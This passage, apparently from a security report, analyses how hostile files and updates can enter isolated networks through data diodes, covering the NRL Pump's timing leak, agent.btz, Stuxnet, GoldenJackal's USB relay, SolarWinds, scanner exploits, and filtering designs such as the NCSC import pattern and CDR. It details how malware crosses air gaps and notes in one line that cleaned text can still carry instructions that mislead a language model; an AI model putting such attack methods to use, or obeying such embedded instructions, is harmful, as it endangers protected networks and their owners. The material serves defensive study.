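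A second security target, *OPSWAT Security Target* (Fernández Otero, 2024), makes a broader claim for the NetWall Optical Diode, whose assurance level is EAL4+. It lists four threats: leaks from the receiving network, attacks on the sending network, disclosure of the sending network's addresses, and attacks from the sending network on the receiving one. The last is the threat that matters to a secret network importing files.

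Fernández Otero argues that one-way flow mitigates most attacks of this kind because most need feedback from the system under attack. A macro that deletes files without further instructions is an exception. The security target gives no figures to support "most", and its requirements control the direction of data but don't block any data because of its contents. So although NetWall's security target lists more threats than Fort Fox's, the NetWall diode offers no more protection against a hostile document.

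In the description of NetWall's receiving software, "data integrity" means that the data arrived intact over a pair of fibres. A buyer could easily mistake this for a claim about hostile files.

### The Pump: letting acknowledgements back

Researchers at the US Naval Research Laboratory tried to make transfers reliable by allowing tightly controlled acknowledgements back to the low side. Kang and Moskowitz (1993), in *A Pump for Rapid, Reliable, Secure Communication*, proposed a trusted device, the Pump, that sits between the two sides and stores up to n messages in a buffer. The Pump acknowledges a message to the low side once the message is in the buffer, then delivers it to the high side and waits for an acknowledgement. It does not forward the high side's acknowledgements or any other high-side messages to the low side.

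The timing of the acknowledgements can still carry secrets if malicious programs run on both sides. The high-side program first stops accepting messages until the buffer fills. The Pump then has no room for a new message until the high-side program accepts an old one, so the program controls when the next acknowledgement goes out. If the shortest possible delay is τ, the program can wait τ to signal a 0 and 2τ to signal a 1.

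To work out how fast this leaks information, let N(k) be the number of different sequences of 0s and 1s that take exactly time k to send. Each sequence ends either in a 0, which takes τ, or in a 1, which takes 2τ. Therefore

N(k) = N(k − τ) + N(k − 2τ).

This is the rule for the Fibonacci numbers, so N eventually grows by a factor of about 1.618 with each τ. The base-2 logarithm of 1.618 is 0.694, so the channel carries about 0.694 bits per τ. Using more than two delays can raise this to at most 1 bit per τ. If τ is a millisecond, the channel leaks about 694 bits per second with the two-delay code, enough to send a 128-bit encryption key in under a fifth of a second.

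The Pump counters this by adding a random delay to each acknowledgement, which makes it harder to tell a 0 from a 1. It adjusts the average delay so that the low side waits about as long as the high side has recently taken to accept messages. This adjustment also slows signalling, because a high-side program that stalls to fill the buffer raises the average and so delays many later acknowledgements. Without malicious software, the added delay barely affects performance, since the low side can't usefully send faster than the high side accepts.

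Kang and Moskowitz drew the random delays from an exponential distribution, which has no upper limit. If there were a limit, the high-side program could wait longer, revealing to the low side that the delay was deliberate.

Kang and Moskowitz estimated that the worst-case leak falls from 1/τ to 1/(nτ), provided the average covers at least n messages. With a buffer of 100 messages and a τ of one millisecond, the limit drops from 1,000 bits per second to 10. At that rate, the same encryption key could still get out in about 13 seconds. They did not fully prove the estimate. For attacks that signal by shifting the average itself, they found a full analysis too complicated and offered the bound as their judgement. Both later worked on *Directed information and the NRL network pump* (Gorantla, Kadloor and colleagues, 2010), which models the Pump in certain situations as a communication system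 with feedback.

Stevens treats a diode as the limiting case of such a device, with no capacity on the return channel, and expects a Pump to be much harder to evaluate. Evaluators have to establish that a Pump sends back only what it should, while an inspector can check that a diode has no return cable.

The Pump makes delivery more reliable but somewhat weakens confidentiality, and it does nothing to stop hostile files. An attacker on the low side gets confirmation that the Pump has accepted the file. If the file then installs a malicious program on the high side, that program can slowly send secrets out through the Pump, which a diode would not allow.

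## Cases of hostile files and updates entering isolated networks

The hardware tests show that a diode would deliver a hostile file intact. Case reports show that attackers have repeatedly gotten such files into isolated networks since at least 2008, including networks that carried top secret material. In nearly every documented case, the malicious software arrived on a USB drive. There appears to be no published case of a hostile file entering a network through a data diode, so these reports are only indirect evidence about diodes.

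### agent.btz on US military networks

In October 2008, analysts at the US National Security Agency noticed a program on a classified military network trying to signal to somebody outside. It was agent.btz, a worm that copies itself from one computer to another. According to Nakashima (2011), in *Cyber-intruder sparks massive federal response*, the worm had infected the networks for both secret and top secret material.

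In the official account, *Defending a New Domain*, William Lynn (2010), then the US deputy defense secretary, wrote that a foreign intelligence agency had put the worm on a flash drive, which somebody inserted into a military laptop at a base in the Middle East. In a talk that September, Lynn added that the person was using the drive to move data from the unclassified network to the classified one (Garamone, 2010, *Lynn: Cyberwarfare Extends Scope of Conflict*), which means the worm came in with an ordinary import.

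Officials told Nakashima that somebody in Afghanistan had probably used the drive at an internet café first. Investigators collected thousands of drives but never identified the one that started the outbreak. Shachtman (2010) reports in *Insiders Doubt 2008 Pentagon Hack Was Foreign Spy Attack* that some officers who worked on the clean-up doubted that spies were responsible, partly because the worm was so unsophisticated. The security company Symantec had put the worm's family in its lowest risk category. Lynn stood by the official account and replied that the Pentagon needed a new strategy if such a weak threat could compromise the network.

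The evidence that data left the network is much weaker. The worm had to contact a controlling computer to learn which files to take and how to send them, and officials told Nakashima they had found no evidence that it ever succeeded. An officer told Shachtman that it was unclear whether any information got out. Lynn's article describes what the worm made possible, a foothold from which data "could be transferred" abroad.

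The worm did have a slower way to get data out. Kaspersky's *Agent.btz* explains that it created a file called thumb.dd on every USB drive connected to an infected computer. The file held information about that computer and the worm's activity logs, in case the worm could not send them over the internet. When somebody plugged the drive into another infected computer, the worm copied the file there. A drive used on a secret machine could thus carry a description of it back to a machine connected to the internet. Red October, a later spying program from a different group, searched drives for these files.

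The infection was disruptive even if nothing leaked. The Pentagon took nearly 14 months to clean its networks, and it banned USB drives from November 2008 to February 2010. Officers in the field objected because they used the drives to download combat imagery and share reports. The integrity failure had therefore reduced availability, with no proven loss of secrets.

### Stuxnet at Natanz

Stuxnet was malicious software that attacked the uranium centrifuges at Natanz, in Iran. An early version travelled inside the project files that engineers use to program industrial controllers. Symantec's *Stuxnet 0.5* reports that when someone plugged a USB drive into an infected computer, Stuxnet infected any project archives on the drive. It could also spread when engineers emailed those archives to each other. Langner's *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2017) adds that the next computer became infected only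 when someone opened the file in the controller maker's software.

The version that researchers discovered in 2010 spread much more aggressively. It exploited a flaw in how Windows handled shortcut files to run automatically from a USB drive, and it could copy itself across a local network. Langner infers that the attackers had lost their earlier access to the plant's engineers, or that they now wanted to attack equipment that outside parties had installed.

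Nobody has published proof of how Stuxnet entered the plant. Symantec's *Stuxnet Dossier* suggests that a contractor or insider brought it in, but labels the whole scenario speculation. The infection records are firmer evidence. Each copy of Stuxnet kept a list of the computers it had passed through, so Symantec could trace about 12,000 infections back to ten initial ones at five organisations, all with a presence in Iran.

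Langner also thinks the attackers went through contractors. In a passage that Schneier (2013) reproduces in *More on Stuxnet*, Langner describes them avoiding "15 firewalls, three data diodes, and an intrusion detection system" by infecting people who already had access. This may be the closest any famous case comes to involving a diode. The numbers are probably illustrative rather than an actual count, and in his account the attackers went around the diodes.

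Stuxnet could carry out its sabotage without sending data out of the network. It could contact servers on the internet, and by late September 2010 Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected machines, about 60% of them in Iran. But the attackers could not expect the computers that program controllers to have an internet connection, so they put everything needed for the sabotage into the file. Reports of new infections from Iran stopped in August, probably because Iran had blocked connections to Stuxnet's servers. Blocking them cut off the attackers' view of the infected machines but would not have removed the sabotage code.

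Langner's analysis describes two forms of sabotage. The older code closed valves so that gas pressure rose inside the centrifuges. It hid this from the operators by replaying 21 seconds of recorded sensor readings in a loop, so their screens showed normal conditions. The newer code raised the speed of the rotors from 63,000 to 84,600 revolutions per minute for 15 minutes, then about a month later slowed them almost to a stop and sped them up again.

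### ESET's survey of 17 frameworks

The security company ESET (2021) reviewed every publicly known malware framework built for air-gapped networks, where a framework is a set of malicious programs that work together. It counted 17, four of which became known in the first half of 2020. The 17 include Stuxnet and agent.btz, according to SecurityWeek.

All 17 malware frameworks that ESET examined used USB drives to cross the air gap, and all of them attacked Windows. More than three-quarters used malicious shortcut files or Windows's autorun feature, either to enter the isolated network or to spread within it. Autorun starts a program when someone plugs in a drive. Other frameworks relied on a user opening a malicious document or installer, or on an accomplice deliberately running the program. ESET found no confirmed attack that used sound, light or radio waves to cross the gap, although laboratory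 researchers have studied those methods extensively.

Every framework ESET counted was capable of espionage, and at least one could also carry out sabotage. This is weak evidence that attackers rarely want to sabotage isolated networks, because ESET counted only malware with a hidden offline channel back to the attacker. It would have excluded a program that arrived on a USB drive, wiped the disks and sent nothing back.

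About half of the frameworks could send data out but not receive commands. Once installed, they carried out fixed tasks, such as copying certain files to the next USB drive. Most of the two-way frameworks understood only a few commands. Spies evidently care more about getting documents out than about controlling the malware that collects them.

We cannot tell from the survey how often attacks on isolated networks succeed. ESET usually discovers new malware through reports that its products send from customers' computers, and isolated computers do not send them. Governments rarely publish details of such attacks. The agent.btz incident was classified until Lynn wrote about it, and Lynn mentioned other successful intrusions into US military networks without describing them.

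An infection behind an inward diode would be particularly hard for outsiders to discover, because no stolen documents would appear elsewhere and no signals would reach the internet. The lack of published cases involving diodes is therefore only weak evidence that diodes keep hostile files out. It may also reflect how few organisations use diodes and how little they publish.

### GoldenJackal and Ruby Jumper

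ESET later described a spying group called GoldenJackal, which attacked isolated computers at a South Asian embassy in Belarus in 2019. Its main tool for crossing the gap, GoldenDealer, used the same USB drives in both directions:

1. On an internet-connected computer, a worm copied itself and GoldenDealer to any drive that somebody plugged in.
2. A member of staff took the drive to an isolated computer and opened what looked like a folder. This installed GoldenDealer, which wrote a description of the computer to the drive.
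3. When the drive returned to the connected computer, GoldenDealer sent the description to the attackers' server. The server replied with programs to run, and GoldenDealer hid them on the drive.
4. On the drive's next visit to the isolated computer, GoldenDealer ran those programs automatically.

The second and fourth steps carried programs inward, and the third carried information out. GoldenDealer marked the drives to track their movements. It changed one character in a drive's boot record when the drive was plugged into a connected computer and a different character when it was plugged into an isolated one, and it exchanged data only through drives that had both marks.

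ESET had to infer parts of this sequence. It never saw the worm from the first step, and it inferred the fake folder from a similar tool used by the same group. It found a program on the connected computer that sent documents from drives to the attackers, but not the one that must have copied documents from the isolated computer to the drive. How GoldenJackal first got into the embassy's connected computers is unknown. The group used a different set of tools against a government organisation in the European Union between May 2022 and March 2024.

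GoldenJackal's method illustrates GCSB's argument for putting incoming and outgoing data on separate paths. If the embassy had imported files through an inward diode and never let a drive return from the isolated side, the third step would have failed.

In December 2025, the security company Zscaler discovered a more recent campaign, Ruby Jumper, which it attributes to a group backed by North Korea. *APT37 Adds New Capabilities for Air-Gapped Networks* (Park, 2026) describes how the campaign uses one tool to infect isolated computers and another to communicate with them. VIRUSTASK hides the files on a USB drive and replaces them with malicious shortcuts that have the same names. Someone who clicks a shortcut on another computer, mistaking it for a familiar document, infects that computer. THUMBSBD then uses a hidden folder on the drive to bring in commands and take out the results.

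Park does not identify any isolated network that Ruby Jumper reached. The campaign is therefore good evidence that attackers are still building tools to reach such networks, but not that these tools succeeded.

### Which of these attacks could cross a diode

Windows could start a program from a USB drive as soon as somebody plugged it in, which is how agent.btz usually spread. With a diode, the receiving program writes files to a folder, where they do nothing until other software processes them or somebody opens them. Replacing drives with a diode would therefore have blocked agent.btz's usual way in as well as its way out.

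Early Stuxnet better illustrates what a diode would let through, because it spread in project files that engineers had good reasons to transfer. The infected files still looked like project files. If a plant had imported them through a diode, they would have arrived intact and infected the first computer whose user opened them in the right software. The same is true of the malicious documents and installers in ESET's survey. A diode probably protects somewhat against malware that depends on the drive itself, but very little against malware inside a file that staff intend to import.

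### What attackers lose without replies

An attack that gets no replies has to carry everything it needs from the start, like the macro in the shipping report. The agent.btz worm was poorly suited to such an attack because it depended on instructions from outside, and its requests for them revealed its presence. NSA analysts built a program that recognised the requests and answered them, and on a test server the reply made the worm permanently dormant. Staff still had to clean the infected computers one at a time.

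Symantec estimates that Stuxnet's creators may have needed five to ten core developers for six months and a replica of the plant's control equipment for testing. They would also have needed the plant's design documents, which Symantec suggests an insider or earlier malware may have stolen. If so, an earlier leak made the sabotage possible. A diode that keeps a network's configuration secret can therefore make blind sabotage harder, even though it doesn't block the sabotage code.

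Despite this preparation, the older attack was fragile. Langner argues that almost any configuration change at the plant could have made it fail or crash, which might have exposed it. Iran later changed the number of centrifuges in each group, which would have disabled the attack. The code partly made up for the lack of outside guidance by monitoring the centrifuges itself, and it stopped before the damage became obvious.

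A simple calculation shows why precision is expensive. Suppose an attack works only if the attacker is right about k separate facts, such as the software version or the number of valves, and has a probability p of being right about each. If the facts are independent,

probability of success = pᵏ.

If each of an attacker's assumptions has an independent 95% chance of being right, an attack that depends on 20 of them succeeds about 36% of the time, while one that depends on only two succeeds about 90% of the time. Altering one process without being noticed may depend on many assumptions, and wiping every disk on only a few. An attacker who receives replies can find out which assumption was wrong and correct it.

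An attacker who gets no replies can still keep sending files. If each attempt used a fresh set of guesses, three attempts at the harder attack would have a 74% chance of at least one success. The attempts would probably share some mistakes, so the actual chance would be lower. Each attempt also gives the defenders another opportunity to notice the attack.

USB drives can carry replies, but slowly. If staff carried one of GoldenJackal's drives back and forth once a week, each round of trial and error would take a week, compared with possibly seconds over the internet. The delay matters least for tasks that need little guidance, which may explain why so many frameworks just look for recent documents and copy them.

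### How an update reaches an isolated network

Software updates are attractive to attackers because administrators install them deliberately, often on many computers and with full privileges, so nobody has to be tricked into opening one. An attacker could interfere at any of the several stages an update passes through on its way to an isolated network.

| Stage | What normally happens | What an attacker could do | Whether checking the maker's signature would reveal it |
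|---|---|---|---|
| Build | The software maker turns source code into an installable program | Add hostile code before the maker signs the program | No |
| Signing | The maker signs the finished file | Steal the signing key and sign a hostile program | No, until the high side learns that the key is no longer valid |
| Download | A low-side computer fetches the update | Supply a different file | Yes |
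| Transfer | The sending program passes the file across the diode | Replace the file while it waits in the queue | Yes |
| Staging | High-side administrators try the update on a few machines | Alter the copy they have approved | Only if somebody checks it again |
| Installation | Other high-side machines fetch and run the update | Alter the copy on the server that distributes it | Yes, if each machine does its own check |

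The SolarWinds attack of 2020 compromised updates to Orion, a program that large organisations use to manage their networks. Attackers broke into SolarWinds, the company that made Orion, and had its build system insert a backdoor, a hidden way to control a computer, into the program. SolarWinds then signed the result and distributed it as a normal update. The company told US regulators that fewer than 18,000 customers may have installed it.

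In 2025, attackers interfered with update downloads for Notepad++, a free text editor. They compromised the company that hosted the editor's website and redirected update requests from selected users to their own servers, which supplied malicious installers. Older versions of the updater did not check downloads strictly enough. In December 2025, the developer released a version that verified the installer's signature and certificate.

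A strict signature check would have helped against the attack on Notepad++, but not against the one on SolarWinds, because SolarWinds itself had signed the hostile update.

### What a valid signature proves

Diode software uses a digest to detect transmission errors, and a digital signature adds a secret to that digest. The maker computes a digest of the update and signs it with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Creating a valid signature requires the private key, so an attacker who controls the low-side sending computer cannot produce one for an altered update.

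The maker's certificate links the public key to a company. It comes from a certificate authority, an organisation that checks such claims. If the signature and certificate are valid, the recipient knows that somebody with access to the company's private key signed exactly these bytes.

A valid signature doesn't show that the company meant to sign hostile code, knew what was in the update, or still had sole control of the key. It also doesn't show that the update is free of accidental flaws or is the latest version. An attacker could offer an old version with known flaws, and its signature would still be valid unless the company had revoked the certificate.

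Stuxnet's attackers used stolen credentials to sign its drivers, which are programs that run with deep access to the operating system. The certificates belonged to two legitimate hardware companies, Realtek and JMicron. Symantec's timeline dates the first signed driver to 25 January 2010. The certificate authority did not revoke Realtek's certificate until 16 July, so for nearly six months the driver had a valid signature from a company that had not written it.

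A computer behind an inward diode can't check with a server whether a certificate has been revoked, because it can't send the query. Administrators have to import lists of revoked certificates instead, and until the latest list arrives, the network may continue to accept a stolen certificate that has already been revoked.

Testing updates on a separate machine first doesn't reliably catch hostile ones either. The SolarWinds backdoor stayed dormant for up to two weeks after installation, so a one-week trial could have ended before it did anything. Stuxnet activated only when it found particular equipment, which a test machine might not have had.

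An inward diode on a network with no outbound path would have stopped much of the SolarWinds attack after the backdoor was installed. The backdoor sent information to the attackers, who chose a small share of the victims for further intrusion. Behind the diode, neither that information nor any stolen documents would have reached them. But an attacker could also put self-contained sabotage code like Stuxnet's into a signed update, and that code would not need to send anything out.

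### When to install a patch

Refusing all updates would keep hostile ones out of an isolated network, but it would also leave old flaws unpatched. Stuxnet spread across local networks partly through a vulnerability that was already two years old. Newer versions of Windows don't have the autorun weakness that agent.btz exploited, yet Kaspersky still detected the worm on 13,832 users' computers in 2013. ESET counts more than ten critical flaws in Windows shortcut handling that Microsoft patched over roughly a decade. A hostile file could exploit any of these flaws on an isolated computer that lacked the patches.

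Many administrators compromise by holding updates back for N days. If an update is malicious, somebody else may discover it during that time. However, the delay also leaves the old flaws unpatched for another N days.

The following illustrative numbers show the trade-off. Suppose an organisation imports 100 updates a year and one in 2,000 is poisoned, which gives five poisoned updates per century. Suppose also that researchers expose half of the remaining poisoned updates every 30 days, and that the organisation never installs one after its exposure. On the other side, 20 of the year's updates fix serious flaws. For each of those, every day of delay brings a 1 in 50,000 chance that an attacker exploits the flaw. This adds 0.04 incidents per century for each day of delay, so

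expected incidents per century = 5 × 2^(−N/30) + 0.04 × N.

| Days held back | Incidents from poisoned updates | Incidents from unpatched flaws | Total per century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 0 | 5.0 |
| 14 | 3.6 | 0.6 | 4.2 |
| 30 | 2.5 | 1.2 | 3.7 |
| 60 | 1.3 | 2.4 | 3.7 |
| 90 | 0.6 | 3.6 | 4.2 |
| 180 | 0.1 | 7.2 | 7.3 |

The total is lowest with a delay of about 46 days, but the best delay depends heavily on the assumptions. If attackers are already exploiting the flaws, the daily risk might be ten times as high. A 14-day delay would then produce 9.2 incidents per century, compared with 5.0 for immediate installation. It therefore makes sense to treat urgent patches differently from routine ones.

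The speed of discovery matters just as much. If exposing half of the poisoned updates took 180 days instead of 30, any delay would raise the total. Long gaps do occur. SolarWinds distributed its first poisoned updates in March 2020 and the public learned of them in December, so a 46-day wait would not have kept them out.

The calculation also treats every incident as equally harmful. A power plant might consider a malicious update to its safety controllers far worse than an infected office computer, and so accept a longer delay for the controllers' updates. Waiting works only if other customers install the same update first and somebody examines it. In the Notepad++ attack, only selected users received the malicious installer, so other users could not have found it by examining their own copies. In such a case, comparing the file's digest with the digest of other customers' copies would be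 a better defence than waiting.

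## What governments require of imported data, and how well filters work

A network can wait for other customers to find a poisoned update, but waiting doesn't help with a document that only it imports. For documents, governments rely mainly on filters, and their rules show which risks experienced users of diodes think a diode doesn't address. In New Zealand's security manual, GCSB's section on diodes specifies how rigorously evaluators must have checked the device, and recommends monitoring the volume of data that crosses it. The section has no requirements for what the data contains, and instead refers agencies to separate rules on imports and exports.

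Monitoring volume can reveal a sudden increase in data, but it can't detect one hostile file. A 50-kilobyte macro would increase a daily feed of 20 gigabytes by 0.00025%.

### Import rules in three countries

New Zealand's import rules are in GCSB's *Data Import and Export* (2025). When an agency imports data through a gateway to a network classified CONFIDENTIAL or above, it must use a purpose-built product to filter out malicious and active content. It should also convert the data to another format before the data enters the network, because conversion, according to GCSB, "can effectively destroy most malicious active content". For example, converting a document to plain text removes its macros because the plain-text format can't store them.

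Active content is anything in a file that a program can execute, such as a macro or a script. It is much easier to find than malicious content, because a filter only has to check the places where a file format stores code. To find malicious content, the filter has to work out what the code would do or match it to code from an earlier attack. An agency that removes all macros doesn't need to know which ones are malicious, but it loses the useful ones too.

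The Australian Signals Directorate's *Data transfers* (June 2026) requires similar scans when staff import data by hand, for instance on a USB drive. Anything that fails must stay in quarantine until somebody reviews it. These rules apply to every classification level. Transfers through gateways and cross-domain solutions must also follow separate rules on content filtering.

Australia also used to require format checks when staff manually imported data to SECRET and TOP SECRET systems. It withdrew that rule in December 2022, according to *ISM-0658*, an unofficial history of the rule. So its rules for manual imports now focus on finding bad content, while New Zealand also recommends changing the form of all imported data.

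US guidance is less prescriptive. NIST's rule on information flow, which *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) reproduces, requires organisations to enforce whatever flow policy they have defined. The accompanying discussion lists one-way hardware and "trustworthy regrading mechanisms" as possible mechanisms. The latter are components that can change the labels on data, so endorsement and declassification would happen there. NIST also notes that organisations consider whether the filters themselves are trustworthy.

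The American defence research agency DARPA gives more specific advice. Bratus's *Best Practices for Secure Data Intake, Data Modeling, and Data Design* warns that errors in the software that receives and validates data create vulnerabilities. Engineers must therefore describe each data format exactly, down to the arrangement of bytes in transmission, and should then generate the validating software from that description instead of writing it by hand.

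### Export rules answer a different threat

NCSC separates the design problem of importing information without malware from that of exporting it without releasing too much. The Australian and New Zealand rules do the same. The table shows their main requirements for secret networks.

| | Import | Export |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Hostile code enters | Secrets leave |
| Australia, manual transfers | Scan for malicious and active content | Review, authorise and sign the data; then check the signature, protective markings and keywords |
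| New Zealand, transfers through gateways | Filter out malicious and active content; preferably convert the format | Get a trusted person's approval; check protective markings and keywords; for highly formatted text, also check data types and ranges |
| Who normally decides | A filter | A designated person, or in Australia possibly an approved service |

A protective marking is a classification such as "SECRET" written on a document. Checking for markings and scanning for viruses cannot replace each other, because a marking check would not detect the macro in the shipping report, and a virus scanner would not flag a malware-free text file that gives a submarine's position.

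In both countries, a person must approve an export from a secret network in advance, but someone usually examines an import only if it has failed a check. This makes sense if the reviewer's main skill is reading, because an experienced officer can often tell from a document's text whether it is secret but can't see a hostile macro there.

The export checks are better at catching mistakes than deliberate leaks. GCSB calls filtering by protective markings "adequate" for less highly classified material, but the Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that keyword filters alone won't stop someone determined to steal data. Malware that creates a file for export can leave out the marking.

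A reviewer's signature adds some protection, because if malware alters the document afterwards, the signature no longer matches and the gateway can refuse the file. But if malware hides a secret in the document before the review, the reviewer may sign the document without noticing. Importing hostile code therefore makes the export checks less reliable, even though each set of rules deals with one direction. Australia's monthly review of transfer logs is one of the few requirements meant to detect abuse in both directions.

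### Attacks on the scanner

A scanner has to open every hostile file that arrives, which makes it a target. Everfox, a company that sells cross-domain products, uses PDF files to explain the problem. Checking a PDF thoroughly requires complicated software, which may mishandle an unusual or invalid file. An attacker who finds such a flaw can take control of the scanner.

Barracuda Networks, a security company, disclosed an attack of this kind in May 2023. Its Email Security Gateway scanned incoming mail for malware and spam. When an email had a TAR archive (a bundle of files) attached, the gateway used the names of the files inside as part of a command to its own operating system. It did not check the names properly, so attackers could put commands in them that the gateway would run. The scan itself set off the attack, so nobody had to open the email. Attackers had been exploiting the flaw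 since at least October 2022. Barracuda eventually told customers to replace every affected gateway, including patched ones.

The damage a compromised scanner can do depends partly on where it sits. On the high side of an inward diode, it gives the attacker a program inside the secret network that can alter every file it handles. On the low side, it remains outside that network but can still approve hostile files or add code to harmless ones. Some organisations scan files on a separate computer, known as a sheep dip, before importing them. This contains an attack on the scanner, but if the scan result is the only check, the attacker can still get a hostile file approved.

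The Australian Cyber Security Centre classes attacks on a cross-domain solution's own defences as "second-order" threats, because they are meant to enable another attack. It recommends designs in which compromising one component does not expose the high side.

### The UK's import pattern

NCSC published a design that deals with this problem, *Pattern: Safely Importing Data*, in July 2018. Glasswall's *Secure UK government networks & systems*, a brochure from a company that sells filters, summarises the pattern and shows how to combine it with a diode. The main steps are:

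1. **Transform.** Software on the low side converts a complex file, such as a word-processor document, into a much simpler format.
2. **Send one way.** The simple file crosses a diode or similar device. The link also performs a protocol break, which means that it discards the network headers that came with the data and builds new ones.
3. **Verify.** A separate component checks that the file follows the rules of the simple format and that its values make sense. It rejects anything else.

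The pattern also calls for the destination computers to block macros and other active code, in case some gets through.

The order matters because the most dangerous step is the transformation, where software has to interpret a complicated file that an attacker may have written. A cautious designer therefore assumes that an attacker will sometimes take over that software. A compromised transformer can send anything across the diode, but the verifier accepts only files in the simple format. Because nothing comes back, the attacker also can't use the verifier's responses to adjust the next file.

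If an engineer reversed the steps and verified the file before transforming it, the verifier would have to parse word-processor documents. It would need the same complicated software as the transformer and would probably have similar flaws. The transformer would be on the high side, and nothing would check its output. This is close to the arrangement that NCSC does not call cross-domain.

Some departments instead wrap a complex file in a simple outer layer, send it through the gateway, and unwrap it on the other side. This protects the gateway because it never has to interpret the file. But a valid wrapper is no evidence that the contents are safe, so somebody still has to check them after unwrapping, as Glasswall points out.

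Everfox's *Implementing the UK National Cyber Security Centre Principles for Cross Domain Solutions* (2024) lists the protections that NCSC recommends against hostile content, including converting complex data to simple types, verifying the structure in hardware, and doing both for any file embedded in another. For industrial sites, NCSC guidance co-issued with the US agencies CISA and the FBI in January 2026 suggests a gateway that translates and inspects traffic before it reaches an obsolete device.

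NCSC is retiring the 2018 pattern. It released a broader architecture in April 2026 and plans to replace the old patterns with new ones over time, according to Digital Watch's *NCSC publishes new cross-domain architecture guidance*. The new guidance describes a pipeline of functions that each add some confidence in the data. The designer still has to decide which functions must come first.

### Why the verifier should be simple

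A small example shows how much easier verification becomes when the format is simple. Suppose a secret network imports records of ship arrivals, and every record has exactly 21 characters:

GBFXT|2026-11-03|0412

The first five characters are a port code, the next group is a date, and the last four digits are a count of containers. The verifier checks one character at a time, accepting only a capital letter in positions 1 to 5, a vertical bar in position 6, a digit in position 7, and so on. It never has to unpack anything, follow a reference to another part of the file, or rely on a number in the file for the length of what follows. Mistakes in these operations cause many of the flaws that attackers exploit in document software.

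Engineers can build such a verifier as a circuit on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose logic the owner configures in advance. An ordinary computer keeps its instructions in memory, and a malformed file can sometimes make a program overwrite them or jump to the attacker's code. A fixed circuit has no such instructions, so a hostile record can't reprogram the verifier as long as the data path cannot reach the chip's configuration. The diode's protection also depends on missing hardware, since it has no return path for data.

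The FPGA is much harder for an attacker to take over than a software scanner, but a designer can still configure it with the wrong rules. It will then reliably accept records that it should reject.

Syntactic validation checks the form of a record, while semantic validation checks whether its values are right in context. "GBFXT|2026-19-03|0412" has the correct pattern of letters and digits, but there is no nineteenth month. A slightly larger circuit could catch that error. The network would need another source of information about the port to check whether 412 containers arrived.

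Signature checks leave a similar gap, as *Trust Boundary Semantic Gaps* (2026) notes. The hostile SolarWinds update, for example, had a valid signature.

A well-chosen message format can make some semantic checks unnecessary. Waterfall Security's *Groundbreaking OT Security Guidance* gives the example of an AI system that sends settings to the software running a factory. If the AI can request that a drum be heated to 352 °C, the factory has to check whether that temperature is safe for that drum. If the AI can only choose a percentage of the permitted temperature range, every value from 0 to 100 is within safe limits, and the factory only has to check the message against its schema, a formal description of what the message may contain. Waterfall concedes that most factories have to use whatever protocols their suppliers provide. Even with the better format, the AI could still choose a temperature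 that is safe but wrong for the product.

### Content disarm and reconstruction

Analysts want documents rather than 21-character records. Content disarm and reconstruction (CDR) takes a file apart and builds a new one from the parts that a policy permits. Antivirus software tries to recognise bad files, but CDR treats every file the same way, so in principle it can remove a macro that nobody has seen before.

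Suppose the shipping report is a modern word-processor file, which is a compressed bundle of smaller files that hold the text, pictures, macros and an index of how they fit together. The attacker has added a macro and a link to a template on a remote server. A typical policy might treat the parts as follows.

| Part of the report | What the CDR software does | Consequence for the analyst |
|---|---|---|
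| Text and tables | Copies them into a new document | No visible change |
| Photograph of a port | Converts it to a plain grid of pixels and saves a new image | Perhaps a slight loss of quality |
| Macro | Leaves it out | The hostile code is gone, as any useful macro would be |
| Link to the remote template | Leaves it out | The layout may change |
| Embedded spreadsheet | Takes it apart in the same way | The figures remain, but automated features may not |
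| Invalid entry in the index | Repairs it, or rejects the whole report | The report opens normally, or does not arrive |

Glasswall combines CDR with the NCSC pattern in five stages. On the low side, its software rebuilds the report to remove active content, then converts it to XML, a text format that marks each piece of data with a named tag. An FPGA checks the structure of the XML. On the high side, the software converts the XML back into a word-processor document and rebuilds it again before delivering it.

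The middle stages add protection that CDR alone does not provide. If the report exploits a flaw in the first rebuilding program, the attacker still has to get harmful data through the FPGA. The program that recreates the document on the high side reads only data that the FPGA has accepted, never the original file.

How well a filter works depends on the policy as well as the software. If the policy allows all spreadsheets with macros because the finance department needs them, an attacker can put hostile code in a spreadsheet. Software updates are even harder to filter, because they consist almost entirely of active content and would be useless without it. The network's operators have to rely on signatures and testing instead.

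Rebuilding a file also changes its bytes, so the supplier's digest or signature will no longer match and can't be used to confirm who wrote the text. To verify that the report came from its supplier, the receiving network has to check the signature before CDR and keep a trustworthy record of the result.

The process does not remove false statements. If the attacker changed the port's reported traffic from 1.4 million containers to 4.1 million, CDR copies the false number into the clean document. Cleaned text can also contain instructions that mislead a language model.

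### Repairing files or rejecting them

CDR software often repairs files that break the rules of their format. Adam Shostack, a security consultant, thinks such repairs are nearly always a mistake. *Validate, Don't Sanitize* (Shostack, 2026) argues that software should reject input that doesn't meet its specification and give a specific error message. Software that repairs bad input has to guess what the sender meant. It may guess wrong even when the sender is honest, and an attacker may be able to exploit the repair.

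Filters can also fail when steps run in the wrong order. Shostack's example is a filter that removes slashes before another step decodes the input. Web addresses often represent a slash as "%2F". Suppose an attacker names a file "..%2Fpayroll". The filter finds no slash and lets the name through. The next step decodes it to "../payroll", which on many systems means a file called "payroll" one folder up, in a folder the filter was supposed to protect.

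This is a serious objection to repair as the last step of an import. It is weaker against the NCSC pattern, where a strict verifier checks the output after the transformation. The verifier rejects a repaired file that breaks the rules of the simple format, but it accepts a valid file even if the repair has changed its meaning.

A gateway that rejects every file that deviates from the official format will also block legitimate work, because many non-malicious programs produce files with slight deviations. An agency can insist on perfect files from a few contracted suppliers, but it has less influence over people who publish reports on the internet.

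### How much filters stop, and how much they damage

A buyer needs at least two numbers to judge a filter: the share of hostile files it stops and the share of good files it blocks or spoils. Glasswall's brochure gives neither. It describes a large UK government agency that had terabytes of data on an isolated network and feared that some of it was malicious. The agency used Glasswall's CDR to import the data within days and had "complete confidence" in the result. This is evidence that the product can process a lot of data quickly. It doesn't show how many hostile files the software would have stopped, because the brochure doesn't establish that any of the original files were hostile.

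Independent laboratories such as AV-Comparatives regularly test antivirus products, counting false alarms as well as detections. Those tests are useful for comparing products, but they mostly use malware that is already circulating. The operators of a secret network have more reason to worry about a file that a foreign agency wrote specially for it. Antivirus products also tend to do better with an internet connection, because many of them check unfamiliar files with the maker's servers, which a scanner behind an inward diode can't reach.

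Glasswall also criticizes antivirus software on isolated networks because it needs an open channel for updates. An inward diode can carry those updates without letting data out, but each update is another import that administrators have to trust.

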